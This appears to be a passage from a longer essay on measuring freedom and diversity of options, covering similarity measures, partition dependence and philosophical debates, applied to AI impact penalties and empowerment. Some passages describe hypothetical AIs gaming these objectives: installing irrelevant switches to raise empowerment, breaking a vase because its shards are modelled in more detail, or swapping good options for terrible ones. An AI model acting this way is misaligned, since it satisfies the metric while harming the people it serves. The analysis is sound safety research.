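Economists turned to similarity because of the problem with plain counting. *On diversity and freedom of choice* (Pattanaik and Xu, 2000) treats any two options as either similar or not. Its rule sorts a menu into as few groups as possible, with all the options in a group similar to each other, and then counts the groups. Menu A has one group and menu B has three. Adding a duplicate never increases the count.

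This rule needs very little information, but it ignores degrees of difference. If trains up to ten minutes apart are similar, the 8:00 and the 8:10 count as one option, while the 8:00 and the 8:11 count as two, just as the 8:00 and the 18:00 do.

Van Hees showed that taking account of how much options differ conflicts with the conditions that led to plain counting. We can trace the conflict from the simple requirement that a menu of two options offers more freedom if the options are further apart.

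The independence condition alone contradicts this requirement. A red-seated train and a bicycle differ more than a red-seated train and a blue-seated train, so the first pair offers more freedom. Under independence, we can remove the red-seated train from both pairs, which implies that a bicycle alone offers more freedom than a blue-seated train alone. But a tandem and a blue-seated train differ more than a tandem and a bicycle, so removing the tandem from both pairs implies that the blue-seated train alone offers more freedom than the bicycle alone.

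A natural repair is to make independence depend on distance. Suppose two menus offer equal freedom, and each gains one option. If the new options are equally far from their nearest neighbours, the menus stay equal. Otherwise, the menu with the more distant newcomer moves ahead. This also leads to a contradiction, as three menus of towns show:

- The row has three towns in a line, with 10 km between neighbours and 20 km between the ends.
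- The small triangle has three towns that are all 10 km apart.
- The long triangle has two towns 10 km apart and a third that is 20 km from both.

Starting with two neighbours and adding a town 10 km away can produce either the row or the small triangle, so these two menus are equal. Starting with two towns 20 km apart and adding one 10 km from the nearer can produce either the row or the long triangle, so these are equal too. But starting with two neighbours and adding a town 20 km away can produce the long triangle, which ranks it above the small triangle even though both equal the row.

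The other conditions are easier to keep. All single-option menus can still rank equally, and the expansion condition needs an exception only for exact duplicates, which should not raise a menu's rank.

Weitzman (1992), in *On Diversity*, avoids the contradiction by always using the most favourable order. The diversity of a set S is

V(S) = max over i of [V(S without i) + d(i, S without i)]

where d is the distance from option i to its nearest neighbour among the rest, and a single option scores a constant, here 1. If the distances come from a tree, as with species that share ancestors, every order gives the same answer, which corresponds to the total length of the branches. With distance equal to 1 minus similarity, menu A scores 1 + 7 × 0.05 = 1.35 and menu B scores 1 + 2 × 0.7 = 2.40.

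The measures differ most in how they treat a long list of options that differ only slightly. The last column of the table gives the number of trains menu A would need to score higher than menu B.

| Measure | Menu A | Menu B | Trains needed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Plain number | 8 | 3 | 4 |
| Weitzman | 1.35 | 2.40 | 30 |
| Vendi score | 1.30 | 2.76 | About 12 million |
| Leinster and Cobbold | 1.05 | 1.88 | No number is enough |

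The average similarity of the trains never falls below 0.95, so Leinster and Cobbold's measure never exceeds 1/0.95, or about 1.05. This ceiling is helpful for seat colours, but a similar one can apply to options that matter, because a small similarity shared by everything on a long menu greatly lowers the score. If any two careers have a similarity of 0.3, 1,000 careers count as at most 3.3 effective options, while Weitzman's measure gives about 700.

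In *A Theory of Diversity*, Nehring and Puppe (2002) start with attributes instead of distances. An attribute is a feature an option may have, such as being cheap, and each attribute has a weight. A menu's diversity is the total weight of the attributes that at least one of its options has. Independence fails here because an option adds only the attributes the menu lacks, which is a reason most travellers would accept. A duplicate adds nothing, and no option can lower the score.

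For menu A, "train" could have a weight of 0.95 and each colour a weight of 0.05, which gives 0.95 + 8 × 0.05 = 1.35, the same as Weitzman's score. In general, however, attributes contain information that distances do not. Compare two menus of three journeys:

- One menu has a journey that is cheap and quiet, one that is quiet and fast, and one that is fast and cheap.
- The other has a journey that is cheap and quiet, one that is cheap and fast, and one that is cheap and scenic.

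On both menus, each journey has two attributes and shares exactly one with each of the others. If all attributes have equal weight, any measure based only on pairwise similarity must rate the menus equally, even though the first covers three attributes and the second covers four. Nehring and Puppe prove that distances between pairs determine diversity only when the attributes have a simple structure, such as a hierarchy or a line.

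The method depends on listing the right features. The two timetables each cover "train", "bus", "morning" and "evening", so they score the same unless the list also includes combinations such as "evening train". An exact duplicate adds nothing, but 30 seat colours still score higher than menu B unless someone gives colour a lower weight.

### Minutes or hours

Any measure based on similarity depends on where the similarities come from. Even when people agree on the distances between options, the result depends on how those distances are scaled. Leinster notes that the base e in Z = e^(−d) is arbitrary. Choosing another base is equivalent to multiplying every distance by a constant.

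That constant can reverse a ranking. The table gives the maximum diversity of each menu of trains from Klemisch-Ahlert's comparison, where the distance between two trains is the time between their departures.

| Unit of time | 8:00, 8:05 and 8:10 | 8:00 and 18:00 |
|---|---|---|
| Hours | 1.08 | 2.00 |
| Minutes | 2.97 | 2.00 |

The timetables are the same in both rows. When time is measured in hours, the similarity between trains five minutes apart is 0.92, so the three early trains count as roughly one option. In minutes, it is below 0.01, so they count as nearly three. The ranking changes when the unit is about four and a half minutes. A programmer who stored times in minutes instead of hours could reverse an AI's preference between the two menus without noticing.

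The same constant affects the penalty that Krakovna and colleagues propose. Replacing the bus with a tram gave a penalty of 0.025 when their similarity was 0.9. If every distance were ten times as large, the similarity would be 0.35 and the penalty would be 0.16. The penalty approaches the original 1/4 when distances are very large and almost disappears when they are very small.

Some measures avoid this problem. In Weitzman's, a change of unit multiplies all the distances by the same factor, so the ranking stays the same as long as every option on its own gets the same constant score. Ba, Mancenido and Pan (2026), in *PLDiv*, propose a score for datasets with a similar property. In its simplest form, their method joins all the items into a network with the shortest possible links, adds up the squared lengths of the links and divides by four. An exact duplicate adds a link of length 0, so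 it doesn't change the score, and doubling every distance multiplies every score by four.

However, adding an option between two others can lower that score. With time measured in hours, trains at 8:00 and 10:00 score 2²/4 = 1. Adding a train at 9:00 replaces the two-hour link with two one-hour links, and the score drops to 0.5.

A measure that ignores the unit still depends on other choices about distance. If Weitzman's measure used the square roots of the distances, menu A would need only nine trains to overtake menu B, instead of 30. Both versions rank the pairs of options in the same order of distance, and differ only in how much further apart some pairs are than others.

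Leinster offers a way to make the choice of similarity concrete. Two equally weighted options with similarity z have a score of 2/(1 + z) at every order, so choosing z means deciding how many options the pair amounts to. A designer could ask a traveller how many options trains at 8:00 and 8:05 amount to. If the answer is 1.1, the similarity is 2/1.1 − 1, or about 0.82, and the unit of distance is about 25 minutes. But a commuter who would miss a connection by taking the later train might answer 2, while a tourist with a free morning might answer 1, so a scale that suits one would be wrong for the other.

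## How the count changes when futures are merged or split

A similarity matrix has one row for each option, so someone has to list the options before grading how alike they are. Listing them means choosing a partition, which divides all possible futures into groups that each count as one option. A score is partition dependent if it changes when the same futures are grouped more finely or more coarsely. Plain counting is the simplest example, since it gives menu A eight options if the seat colours form separate groups and one if they don't.

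### Lumping and splitting species

Biologists who classify organisms have long divided into "lumpers", who put similar populations into one species, and "splitters", who separate them. They disagree partly about what a species is. Under the biological species concept, populations that can interbreed belong to the same species. Under the phylogenetic species concept, a species is the smallest group with a common ancestry that biologists can tell apart from other groups. Birds on two neighbouring islands that could interbreed but have different plumage might be one species under the biological concept and two under the phylogenetic one.

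Agapow, Bininda-Emonds and colleagues (2004), in *The impact of species concept on biodiversity studies*, compared existing classifications of the same groups of organisms under a phylogenetic concept and some other one. The phylogenetic surveys found 48% more species, with smaller populations and ranges. Isaac, Mallet and Mace (2004), in *Taxonomic inflation*, argue that the number of recognized species is growing rapidly mostly because known subspecies are being promoted to species, not because new ones are being discovered. The number of known primate species has more than doubled since 1982. *Predictors of taxonomic splitting and its role in primate conservation* attributes this to new data and new ways of distinguishing populations as well as to new species concepts, so better knowledge probably explains some of the increase.

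Splitting also changes which species are classed as threatened. *Implications of changing species definitions for conservation purposes* notes that the new species inevitably have smaller ranges and populations than the original species, so many more of them meet the criteria for the Red List of threatened species. If a list treated any species with fewer than 10,000 individuals as threatened, splitting a species of 15,000 into two of 7,500 would add two threatened species, even though the number of animals stayed the same. The effect may be modest in practice, since the primate study found that splitting was not the overwhelming cause of primates' threat statuses.

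A threshold could have the opposite effect. If an AI protected only options with a weight of at least 1%, it would protect an option with a weight of 4%. But if that option were split into eight equal parts, each would have a weight of 0.5%, and the AI could remove all eight.

When only one type splits, the change in the Hill number depends on the order q. Suppose a traveller uses a train, a bus and a bicycle equally often, and someone then splits the train into eight types by seat colour, which the traveller uses equally often. The Hill number rises from 3 to 10 at q = 0, to 6 at q = 1 and to 4.2 at q = 2.

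### Equal chances and identical buses

The principle of indifference is an old rule that gives every possibility the same probability when there is no reason to favour any of them. The future-task reward that Krakovna and colleagues proposed in 2020 follows this rule by treating every state as equally likely to be the next goal.

The rule gives each listed possibility the same probability, so its answer depends on how the possibilities are listed. Suppose an AI has no idea how a traveller will want to get to town. If it lists a train, a bus and a bicycle, the train gets a probability of 1/3. If it instead lists the train once for each of eight seat colours, the train options together get 8/10, even though the AI has learned nothing more about the traveller.

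Economists know a similar difficulty as the red bus and blue bus problem. It arises in the logit model, a standard way to predict choices, which gives option i the probability

P(i) = e^(vᵢ) / Σ e^(vⱼ)

where vᵢ is how attractive the option is. The ratio between two options' probabilities depends only on those two options. Suppose a commuter finds a car and a red bus equally attractive, so that each has a probability of 1/2. The bus company then paints half of its buses blue, which makes no difference to the commuter. If the modeller lists the blue bus as a third option, the logit model gives each option 1/3. It therefore predicts that a coat of paint will cut car use by a third. A sensible prediction would leave the car at 1/2 and give each bus 1/4.

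The same duplication affects the model's value for the whole menu, ln Σ e^(vⱼ). If every option has an attractiveness of 0, this value is the logarithm of the number of options, so the paint raises it from ln 2 to ln 3. Heitzig and Potham's measure of power also takes the logarithm of a sum, in this case over goals, so splitting goals can raise it too.

The usual repair is the nested logit model, which puts the buses in a group of their own. With the same attractiveness for every option, the effective number of options becomes

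1 + 2^λ

The parameter λ lies between 0 and 1. At λ = 1 the buses count as two separate options and the total is 3. At λ = 0.5 the total is 2.41, and it approaches 2 as λ approaches 0. Economists can estimate λ from records of how travellers switch between options, but they still have to decide which options belong in the same group.

### How people respond to groupings

People's probability judgments also depend on how the possibilities are partitioned. Fox and Clemen (2005), in *Subjective Probability Assessment in Decision Analysis*, report five studies in which people judged the probabilities of a list of events and leaned towards giving each event the same probability. Fox and Clemen suggest that people start from equal probabilities (the "ignorance prior") and adjust them too little.

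A chapter by Fox, Bardolet and Lieb in Zwick and Rapoport's *Experimental Business Research* (2005) describes a study of members of a society of decision analysts, who were experts in the kind of judgment it tested. They estimated how many members the society would have in five years. One group saw five ranges, only one of which was above 1,000, and gave a median probability of 12% that membership would be above 1,000. Another group saw five ranges, four of which were above 1,000, and gave a median of 27%.

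In another study, business students estimated where two stock indices would close at the end of the year. Each student saw four ranges for each index. One version had "4,000 or below" as a single range, and the other split that range into three. The last digit of a student's telephone number determined which version went with which index, so the students could tell that the ranges were arbitrary. The table shows the median probability that the index would close at 4,000 or below.

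| Index | Median self-rated knowledge (0 to 10) | As one range of four | As three ranges of four |
|---|---|---|---|
| Jakarta | 0 | 25% | 75% |
| NASDAQ | 7 | 25% | 50% |

For the Jakarta index, the answers match an equal division exactly. Knowledge of the NASDAQ reduced the effect but did not remove it.

Fox and Clemen found that the number of lines in a list affected people's probability estimates in a way that being reminded of forgotten possibilities could not explain. They asked for the probability that a school other than Wharton would next top a ranking of business schools. Naming Chicago, Harvard and other schools within the question did not raise the answers, but giving each school its own line and its own probability raised the total.

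People also divide money by category. Fox, Ratner and Lieb asked participants to divide a university's financial aid among income ranges, and told them that the ranges were arbitrary. Families with incomes of up to $75,000 received 96% of the aid when five of the six ranges covered them, but 48% when only one did. Xing, Williams and colleagues (2020), in *Partition dependence in financial aid distribution to income categories*, repeated the study with 121 people at an American university where students had protested about financial aid. They thought strong opinions might weaken the effect, but the figures were almost the same, at 94.7% and 49.4%. The effect also appeared in a second experiment, in which participants saw both sets of ranges and used their student number to pick one.

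Other experiments by Fox, Ratner and Lieb are closer to the problem of counting options. In one, participants divided a donation among one international charity and four local ones. The international charity received an average of 21% when all five appeared in a single list, and 55% when the local ones appeared under a shared heading. In another, participants chose three films from a list of six, and what seemed like a varied selection depended on the list's headings. When the headings were genres, 47% of participants chose one film from each genre and 47% chose one from each country. When the headings were countries, the figures were 20% and 63%.

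Later attempts to repeat this work have had mixed results:

- Li (2022), in *Diversification bias and partition dependence*, repeated three of the experiments with 607 people online and found partition dependence in all of them. The effect in the financial aid study was smaller than in the original, at 2.1 standard deviations instead of 3.5. The original finding that experience reduces the effect did not hold up.
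- Reichelson, Zax and colleagues (2018), in *Partition Dependence in Consumer Choice*, ran three experiments on an earlier claim that people choose a sweet more often when it has a bowl to itself, and could not reproduce it.
- Ding and Feldman (2025), in *Revisiting partition priming in judgement under uncertainty*, tested 603 people on questions whose wording suggests different partitions. For example, asking whether Sunday will be hotter than every other day next week suggests two possibilities, while asking which day will be hottest suggests seven. They mostly reproduced the original effects on probability judgments, though in weaker form, but found no consistent effect on a choice between rewards.

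The effect therefore seems reliable when people divide a total among listed categories, and less so when they simply pick things. This matters for proposals to learn the weights of options from human feedback, because people who assign weights are also dividing a total. Fox, Bardolet and Lieb describe a study in which business students weighted the features of possible jobs. They report that one group gave job security a weight of 0.30. Another group saw it as two features, the stability of the firm and the security of the individual job, and gave them 0.20 and 0.24. Splitting the feature raised its total weight by almost half. If an AI learned weights from such a questionnaire, they would depend partly on how the questionnaire divided the features.

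### Adding detail to empowerment

Empowerment changes in a predictable direction when someone merges states. Let S be the detailed state and G the group that contains it. For any way of choosing actions,

I(A;S) = I(A;G) + I(A;S|G)

The last term is the information that the action carries about the details within a group. It can't be negative, so merging states never raises the mutual information. Since this holds for every way of choosing actions, merging also never raises empowerment, which is the maximum mutual information, and splitting states therefore never lowers it.

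The largest increases come from details that the person controls. Suppose the traveller on menu B can also leave a reading lamp on or off at home, with no effect on the journey. If the state records the lamp, the three vehicles become six combinations of vehicle and lamp, and empowerment rises from 1.58 bits to 2.58. Adding three new vehicles would raise it by the same amount. Each independent switch of this kind doubles the number of options and so adds 1 bit, regardless of what it does. Ten such switches would multiply the count by 1,024, so an AI that maximizes the score has a reason to install them.

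Recording a detail that the person does not control can raise the score. The taxi driver who mishears one request in ten gives a traveller 0.53 bits of empowerment. Suppose the state also records whether the driver misheard. Anyone who knows the destination and this record can work out which town the traveller asked for, so the mutual information rises to 1 bit, even though the traveller still ends up in the wrong town one time in ten. Recording the weather adds nothing if the weather affects neither the journey nor the traveller's choice.

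Sensors have the same effect because they determine which states an agent can distinguish. Salge and colleagues discuss the hypothesis that evolution increases organisms' empowerment, and ask whether a new sensor would increase it. A sensor that adds to what an organism already perceives can't lower its empowerment. If an assistant measures a person's options through its own cameras, a sharper camera could raise the person's score without changing what the person can do.

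### A vase with many arrangements of shards

Splitting a state can raise or lower relative reachability. For example, suppose an AI can break the only vase in a room. If the model has only the states "intact" and "broken", breaking the vase removes one of two reachable states, and Krakovna and colleagues' penalty is 1/2.

Now split "broken" into m arrangements of the shards, so that there are m + 1 states. Suppose the AI can rearrange the shards freely. After breaking the vase it can still reach all m arrangements, and it has lost only the intact vase. Ignoring time, the penalty is

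1/(m + 1)

Suppose instead that each arrangement is permanent, but that the AI could have produced any of them by choosing how to break the vase. After the break, it has lost the intact vase and the other m − 1 arrangements. The penalty is then

m/(m + 1)

A more realistic possibility is that the shards fall at random and stay where they land. Before the break, each arrangement had a reachability of 1/m, because the AI could break the vase but not choose the result. The break takes the reachability of the intact vase from 1 to 0 and that of m − 1 arrangements from 1/m to 0. The arrangement that occurs becomes easier to reach, which the penalty does not count. The total loss is 1 + (m − 1)/m, and dividing by the number of states gives

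(2m − 1)/(m(m + 1))

| Arrangements of shards (m) | AI can rearrange them | AI chooses one, which is permanent | One occurs at random and is permanent |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.50 | 0.50 | 0.50 |
| 9 | 0.10 | 0.90 | 0.19 |
| 99 | 0.01 | 0.99 | 0.02 |

Someone who wants to put flowers in the vase loses the same thing in every row, but the differences between rows can change what the AI does. Suppose walking through the vase saves time worth 1 point, and the penalty coefficient β is 4. With one broken state, the penalty is 2 points, so the AI walks around the vase. With nine broken arrangements that the AI can switch between, the penalty is 0.4 points, so the AI breaks the vase.

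Adjusting β would not solve the problem if the model describes some objects in more detail than others. Suppose a room has two identical vases. The model gives the first vase nine arrangements of shards, which the AI can switch between, and the second a single broken state. The penalty is 0.1 for breaking the first and 0.5 for breaking the second. An AI that had to break one would choose the first because the model describes its shards in more detail.

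A penalty for lost empowerment would behave similarly. If the broken vase counts as one state, breaking it reduces empowerment by 1 bit. If it counts as nine possible arrangements, the loss is 0.15 bits when the AI can rearrange the shards and 3.32 bits when it chooses one permanent arrangement.

When attainable utility is measured with random reward functions, breaking a vase lowers the average best score by 0.17 if the model has one broken state, but by only 0.009 if it has nine arrangements of the shards and the AI can switch between them. A reward function that scores only whether the vase is intact gives the same loss in both models, but choosing it means deciding that the arrangement of the shards does not matter.

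### Finest and natural partitions

One possible fix is to use the finest partition, which separates futures that differ in any way the model can represent. The designer then no longer chooses which futures to merge, but whatever the model represents in the most detail has the most influence on the count, as with the two vases. The score would also change with every improvement to the model.

A quantity that varies smoothly has no finest partition, and however small the groups are, the result still depends on which variable is divided. Suppose a 60 km journey takes between one and two hours. If a designer divides the possible times into equal slices, half of the slices contain journeys under 90 minutes. The same journeys have average speeds between 30 and 60 km/h, and those under 90 minutes are faster than 40 km/h. If the designer divides the speeds into equal slices instead, two thirds of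 the slices contain journeys under 90 minutes.

Adjusting for the size of each group works better when people agree on a unit of size. Bogard, West and Fox (2026), in *How common depictions of wealth distributions can bias people to underestimate inequality*, asked 165 Americans how wealth should ideally be divided. Participants gave the richest fifth of the population 27% when it was one group, and 48% when the researchers split it into three. In a later experiment with 402 people, the grouping affected judgments of fairness when participants saw each group's share of total wealth, but had no statistically significant effect when they saw the average wealth per percentile of the population. Dividing by group size is possible here because everyone can agree on how many people are in each group. Futures have no agreed unit of this kind. For example, the same group of journeys has one size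 if we divide the possibilities into equal intervals of time, and another if we divide them into equal intervals of speed.

Another possible fix is to use a natural partition, one that most people would see as the obvious way to divide the possibilities. Fox, Bardolet and Lieb give the example of a firm that wants to know whether a client will accept its bid, where the firm can list one outcome for each bidder. They add that most situations have no such partition, and cite future interest rates, which a forecaster could divide into ranges in many ways.

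A wheelchair user might group travel options by step-free access before grouping them by vehicle, so that a bus with a ramp and a bus without one are very different options. The dispute over species is also a reason for caution. Species have a better claim to be natural groups than most sets of options do, because whether two populations interbreed is a fact about the animals, yet biologists still disagree enough to change the count by 48%.

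### Using several partitions

When there is no natural partition, Fox, Bardolet and Lieb recommend asking for judgments under several partitions and trying to reconcile them. An AI could similarly average its count over several partitions, but it would need to know which to include and how much weight to give each.

Menu A still ranks above menu B if every possible partition is weighted equally, because the average number of groups then depends only on the number of items. The eight trains on menu A can be divided into groups in 4,140 ways, with an average of 4.1 groups. The three vehicles on menu B can be divided in five ways, with an average of 2. To reverse the ranking, the AI would have to give more weight to partitions that put the trains together, which requires knowing that the trains are similar.

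A short list of partitions has a similar weakness. If the AI can rearrange the shards, the penalty for breaking the vase averages 0.30 over the models with one and nine arrangements. Adding the model with 99 arrangements lowers the average to 0.20.

Comparing partitions is more useful as a test of whether the choice of partition matters. Menu B has more options than a menu with a single train whether one counts items, kinds of vehicle, or only public and private transport, so an AI could rank those two menus without choosing a partition. When the ranking changes with the partition, as it does for menus A and B, the AI would know that it needs more information, perhaps from the traveller.

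Answers under different partitions can also help to correct human judgments. Suppose a person's reported probability r is a mixture of an equal division and an underlying belief p:

r = λ × k/n + (1 − λ) × p

Here the event covers k of the n listed ranges, and λ is now the weight on the equal division. For the NASDAQ, the median answers were 0.25 with k/n = 1/4 and 0.50 with k/n = 3/4. Subtracting one equation from the other gives λ = 0.5, and substituting this gives p = 0.25. For the Jakarta index, the same calculation gives λ = 1, which means the answers depended only on the partition and the equations can't be used to estimate p.

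*Entropy Regularized Belief Reporting* (2025) develops a different model for the same purpose. It assumes that people want to report something close to their underlying belief but also prefer to remain noncommittal. That preference pulls their answers towards an equal division, and the model can be used to infer the belief from the reports. This kind of correction could improve the weights an AI learns from people, provided they have a settled view to recover. Someone who has never thought about how much two options matter may not have one, like the students who knew nothing about the Jakarta index.

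### Giving the parts a similarity of 1

The remaining fix is to let someone split an option but record that the parts are identical. With Leinster and Cobbold's measure, splitting a train option into eight seat colours doesn't change the count, as long as the colours have a similarity of 1 to each other and the train's original weight is divided among them.

The condition about weights is essential. In the version of relative reachability that uses similarity, suppose all arrangements of the shards have a similarity of 1 to one another and 0 to the intact vase. After the break, every broken state counts as fully reachable whether or not the shards can still move, so the penalty is the same in both cases. But each of the m arrangements still has an equal weight in the average, so the penalty is 1/(m + 1), which falls from 0.50 to 0.01 as m rises from 1 to 99.

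The penalty is independent of m only if the arrangements share a fixed total weight. If the intact vase has weight 1/2 and the arrangements share the other 1/2, the penalty is 1/2 for any m. A designer could set these weights by hand, which amounts to choosing the partition "intact or broken". The weights that maximize diversity would also split this way, but they come from the similarity matrix.

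The table shows the penalty, with these shared weights, for an AI that chooses one permanent arrangement, under three assumptions about how similar the arrangements are.

| Similarity of arrangements | m = 1 | m = 9 | m = 99 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.50 | 0.50 | 0.50 |
| 0.9 | 0.50 | 0.54 | 0.55 |
| 0 | 0.50 | 0.94 | 0.99 |

This is better than having to choose between one option and many, because a small error in similarity has a small effect once the weights are right. If a designer sets the similarity at 0.9 when it should be 1, the penalty never rises above 0.55, however finely the model describes the shards.

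But this fix works only for splits marked as unimportant in the matrix, so deciding what to merge becomes deciding which similarities to set to 1. Someone who wants the vase for flowers has no reason to distinguish one heap of shards from another, but a restorer would care whether the pieces were together in a box or scattered down a drain, and would object to a matrix that gave those two futures a similarity of 1.

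## Whether a person's values must enter the count

The restorer and the person with the flowers would group the shards differently because they want different things. If every grouping reflects somebody's purposes, a count of options can't be neutral between people whose purposes differ. Philosophers have long disagreed about whether one can measure how much freedom a person has without first deciding what is worth doing.

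### Traffic lights and worship

The philosopher Charles Taylor argued in 1979 that one cannot, in an essay later reprinted in a collection as *What's wrong with negative liberty* (1985). Taylor compares London with Albania, whose communist government had banned religion:

1. If freedom is just the absence of restrictions, the place that restricts fewer acts is freer.
2. Traffic lights stop Londoners every day. Only a minority of them worship in public, and most of those do so once a week.
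3. London's many traffic lights therefore restrict more acts than a ban on public worship does.
4. Yet it would be absurd to call Albania the freer country.

Taylor concludes that restrictions differ in significance as well as number, and that their significance depends on human purposes. Restricting religion is more significant than making people wait a minute at a junction, because religion is central to many people's understanding of their lives.

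A defender of counting can dispute the arithmetic. A ban on religion also stops people from teaching, marrying and burying their dead as their faith requires, so it restricts more than one act a week. Some theorists count combinations of acts instead of single acts, as the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Positive and Negative Liberty* explains. Suppose a person can spend each Sunday in one of four ways, one of which is worship. A year of 52 Sundays allows 4⁵² combinations, and a ban on worship leaves 3⁵², or about one in three million. A red light that delays a driver by one minute leaves nearly all the combinations open.

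This gives the answer Taylor wanted, but not for Taylor's reason. If the four ways of spending a Sunday were four flavours of ice cream, banning one flavour would remove the same share of the combinations, so the count still gives no reason to mind losing worship more than losing a flavour.

### Freedom as a volume of space and time

In *A Measure of Freedom* (1999), the philosopher Ian Carter tries to measure the amount of freedom without valuing its content. Côté (2021), in *Measuring Freedom, and its Value*, sets out the method. Carter starts with a formula from another philosopher, Hillel Steiner:

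F / (F + U)

F is the number of acts a person is free to do, and U is the number that other people prevent. An act is a bodily movement, and it counts once however many descriptions it has. A driver who puts an arm out of the window to signal a turn has done one act. Carter weights each act by how much space and time the movement and its foreseeable consequences take up. If two acts have overlapping consequences, as when a person could fire the same shot with either hand, Carter counts the shared part once.

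Carter divides space and time into small cells to keep the number of acts finite. Côté wonders why the cells are necessary, since one could measure the whole region directly, just as one can measure a volume without dividing it into grains. This would avoid some of the trouble with partitions, because dividing a region more finely does not change its size.

Carter's measure could also rank the two menus as most travellers would. Suppose each journey takes up 100 units of space and time, and the eight trains on menu A have 95 of those units in common. Menu A then covers 95 + 8 × 5 = 135 units. If the train, bus and bicycle on menu B follow separate routes, menu B covers 300. Menu A would need 42 trains to cover more than menu B.

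However, this result depends on the overlap rule, which conflicts with counting combinations. If any of ten activities in town can follow any journey, menu A gives 80 combinations and menu B gives 30. Counting combinations helped with the ban on worship, but here it ranks the eight trains of menu A above menu B again. *Value Neutrality and the Ranking of Opportunity Sets* (Garnett 2016) describes how the philosopher Matthew Kramer raised this conflict over Carter's own example, a shop with many brands of washing powder. Carter conceded that the formula was probably at fault.

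Physical extent is also an unreliable guide to variety. Garnett compares a list of fifty merlots with a list of fifty different kinds of wine. Drinking any of them has much the same physical effects, so the two lists have about the same extent, although the second is far more varied. Extent doesn't reflect importance either. In Côté's example, someone who can start an avalanche by clapping gains freedom in proportion to the space the avalanche covers, whereas a silent prayer takes up almost no space.

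The economist Robert Sugden objects that physics is only one point of view, and that a biologist or an artist would measure change differently. Carter replies that a measure can be chosen for moral reasons, such as respect for autonomy, and still not favour one way of life over another. That is a fair defence of having moral reasons for a measure, but a measure of physical extent does seem to favour people whose plans involve moving a lot of matter.

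### Three terrible options

Carter's reasons for wanting such a measure do not depend on the formula. As Côté reports them, a released prisoner is glad to be free without planning to do anything in particular. Freedom also resembles money because it is useful for goals a person has not yet formed. A liberal state should not decide which ways of life are worthwhile, and having choices is part of living a life of one's own. The designers of option-counting AIs rely on similar reasons when they say that people's goals change and are hard to identify from outside.

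The economist Amartya Sen objects that a menu of three terrible options does not give a person as much freedom as a menu of three good ones. *Freedom of Choice in a Social Context* (Bervoets, 2006) quotes his view that the freedom a menu gives "must depend to a crucial extent on how I value the elements" on it. Suppose a traveller can reach town only by crossing a minefield, swimming a flooded river or riding in a lorry with no brakes. Under a plain count, this menu scores the same as one with a train, a bus and a bicycle. With a second minefield added, the dangerous menu would score higher.

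One reply is that Sen confuses having more freedom with having better freedom. Garnett compares freedom to a bag of apples, where having better apples does not mean having more of them. Côté likewise holds that the quality of options affects the value of a person's freedom but not its amount.

This settles how to use the word "amount", but someone writing an objective for an AI needs a number worth maximizing. An AI that maximizes the amount of freedom would replace three good options with four terrible ones, even if the philosophers are right that the person would then have more freedom.

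One could instead value each menu by its best item, according to the person's own preferences. Sen's objection does not require this, and the number of options would no longer matter. By this measure, a traveller who prefers the train would lose nothing if the bus and the bicycle disappeared. The AI would also have to know that the traveller prefers the train. A milder version weights every option by its importance, but the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy entry raises a similar doubt. Once options are weighted, it is unclear what the idea of overall freedom adds to a list of valuable freedoms.

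### Options that a reasonable person might choose

On a middle position that goes back to Jones and Sugden (1982), an option counts if a reasonable person might choose it, whether or not this person would. Pattanaik and Xu, who had proved the theorem about plain counting, adopted a version of this in 1998. In Côté's statement of their condition, a new option adds freedom if one rational person could prefer it to everything on the menu and another could prefer something already there. It adds nothing if no rational person could prefer it to anything on the menu. The minefield therefore adds nothing to a menu of a train, a bus and a bicycle.

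Puppe and Xu, in *Essential Alternatives and Freedom Rankings*, rank menus by their essential options. They call an option essential to a menu if removing it would reduce the person's freedom. To compare two menus, they pool all the options, find which are essential in the pool, and count how many of these each menu contains. If every option is always essential, this method gives the same ranking as the plain count.

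One can decide which options are essential by using a list of preference orderings, each ranking all the options from best to worst. An option is essential if at least one ordering puts it first. The orderings might be those of the person's possible future selves, of everyone in the person's society, or of any reasonable person. The list has much the same role as the family of possible goals in Heitzig and Potham's measure.

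This handles Sen's example, because if every reasonable ordering puts one of the good options first, none of the terrible ones is essential in the pool.

The result for menus A and B depends on whether it is reasonable to prefer an option for its seat colour. Suppose menu B's train is also on menu A, and some reasonable travellers prefer trains, some buses and some bicycles.

- If nobody cares about colour, the eight trains tie for first place in some orderings. Counting all of them would give eight again, although removing any one would cost nobody anything. Puppe and Xu point out that orderings without ties avoid this. If every ordering breaks the tie in favour of menu B's train, menu A has one essential option and menu B has three.
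- If each colour is some reasonable traveller's favourite, menu A has eight essential options and menu B still has three.

Including a few people who have a favourite colour therefore reverses the ranking. The rule cannot reflect that the colours matter only slightly. Puppe and Xu acknowledge that it ignores how similar the options are and how strongly people prefer them.

The ranking can also go round in a circle. Suppose there are three slow trains, each of which is some traveller's favourite when there is no express, but every reasonable traveller prefers the express to any of them. Following the pattern of an example in Puppe and Xu:

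- The slow trains beat a bus and a bicycle by 3 to 2.
- The bus and the bicycle beat the express by 2 to 1.
- The express beats the slow trains by 1 to 0, because none of the slow trains is essential once the express is in the pool.

An AI that kept replacing each menu with a better one would end up where it started. One of Pattanaik and Xu's 1998 rules produces the same cycle here. It counts the favourites on each menu separately, leaving out any that nobody would choose if it were added to the other menu.

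A less demanding version, also from Puppe and Xu, requires knowing only whether each option is at least as good as the person's present situation. The options that pass this test are essential, and if none passes, all of them are. An AI could learn this more easily than a full ranking. But the eight trains would all pass, so this version removes bad options but not trivial ones.

### An option nobody wants yet

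Under American law, landowners once controlled the space above their land to an indefinite height. Before aircraft, hardly anyone had reason to fly over a farm. Later, letting landowners veto flights would have made air travel almost impossible, so Congress declared the airways a public highway, and the Supreme Court upheld that view in 1946.

A count based on the preferences of an earlier century would have given no weight to the right to fly over farms. A list of reasonable preferences could have given it weight only if whoever wrote the list had thought of flying. Sugden objects more generally that any measure that relies on what people might normally choose is biased against originality.

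| Rule | Menu A or menu B | Three terrible or three good options | An option nobody wants yet |
|---|---|---|---|
| Plain number | A | Equal | Counts fully |
| Carter's physical extent | B, if overlaps count once | Whichever takes up more space and time | Counts according to its extent |
| Best item for this person now | Equal, for someone who wants any train | Good | Does not count |
| Essential options | B, unless people may reasonably choose by colour | Good | Counts if the list includes someone who would choose it |

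Uncertainty about future wants is also a reason to prefer varied options to numerous ones. Garnett considers someone who believes a blue car is the best way to travel but may be mistaken. A train is a better backup than a red car, because whatever is wrong with the blue car is probably wrong with the red one too.

Judging variety involves values. Being free to become a poet or a baseball pitcher seems to offer more variety than being free to become a pitcher or a shortstop. Someone who sorted careers by their first letter would disagree, because "poet" and "pitcher" both start with "p". Garnett argues that our usual way of sorting careers reflects our practical interests.

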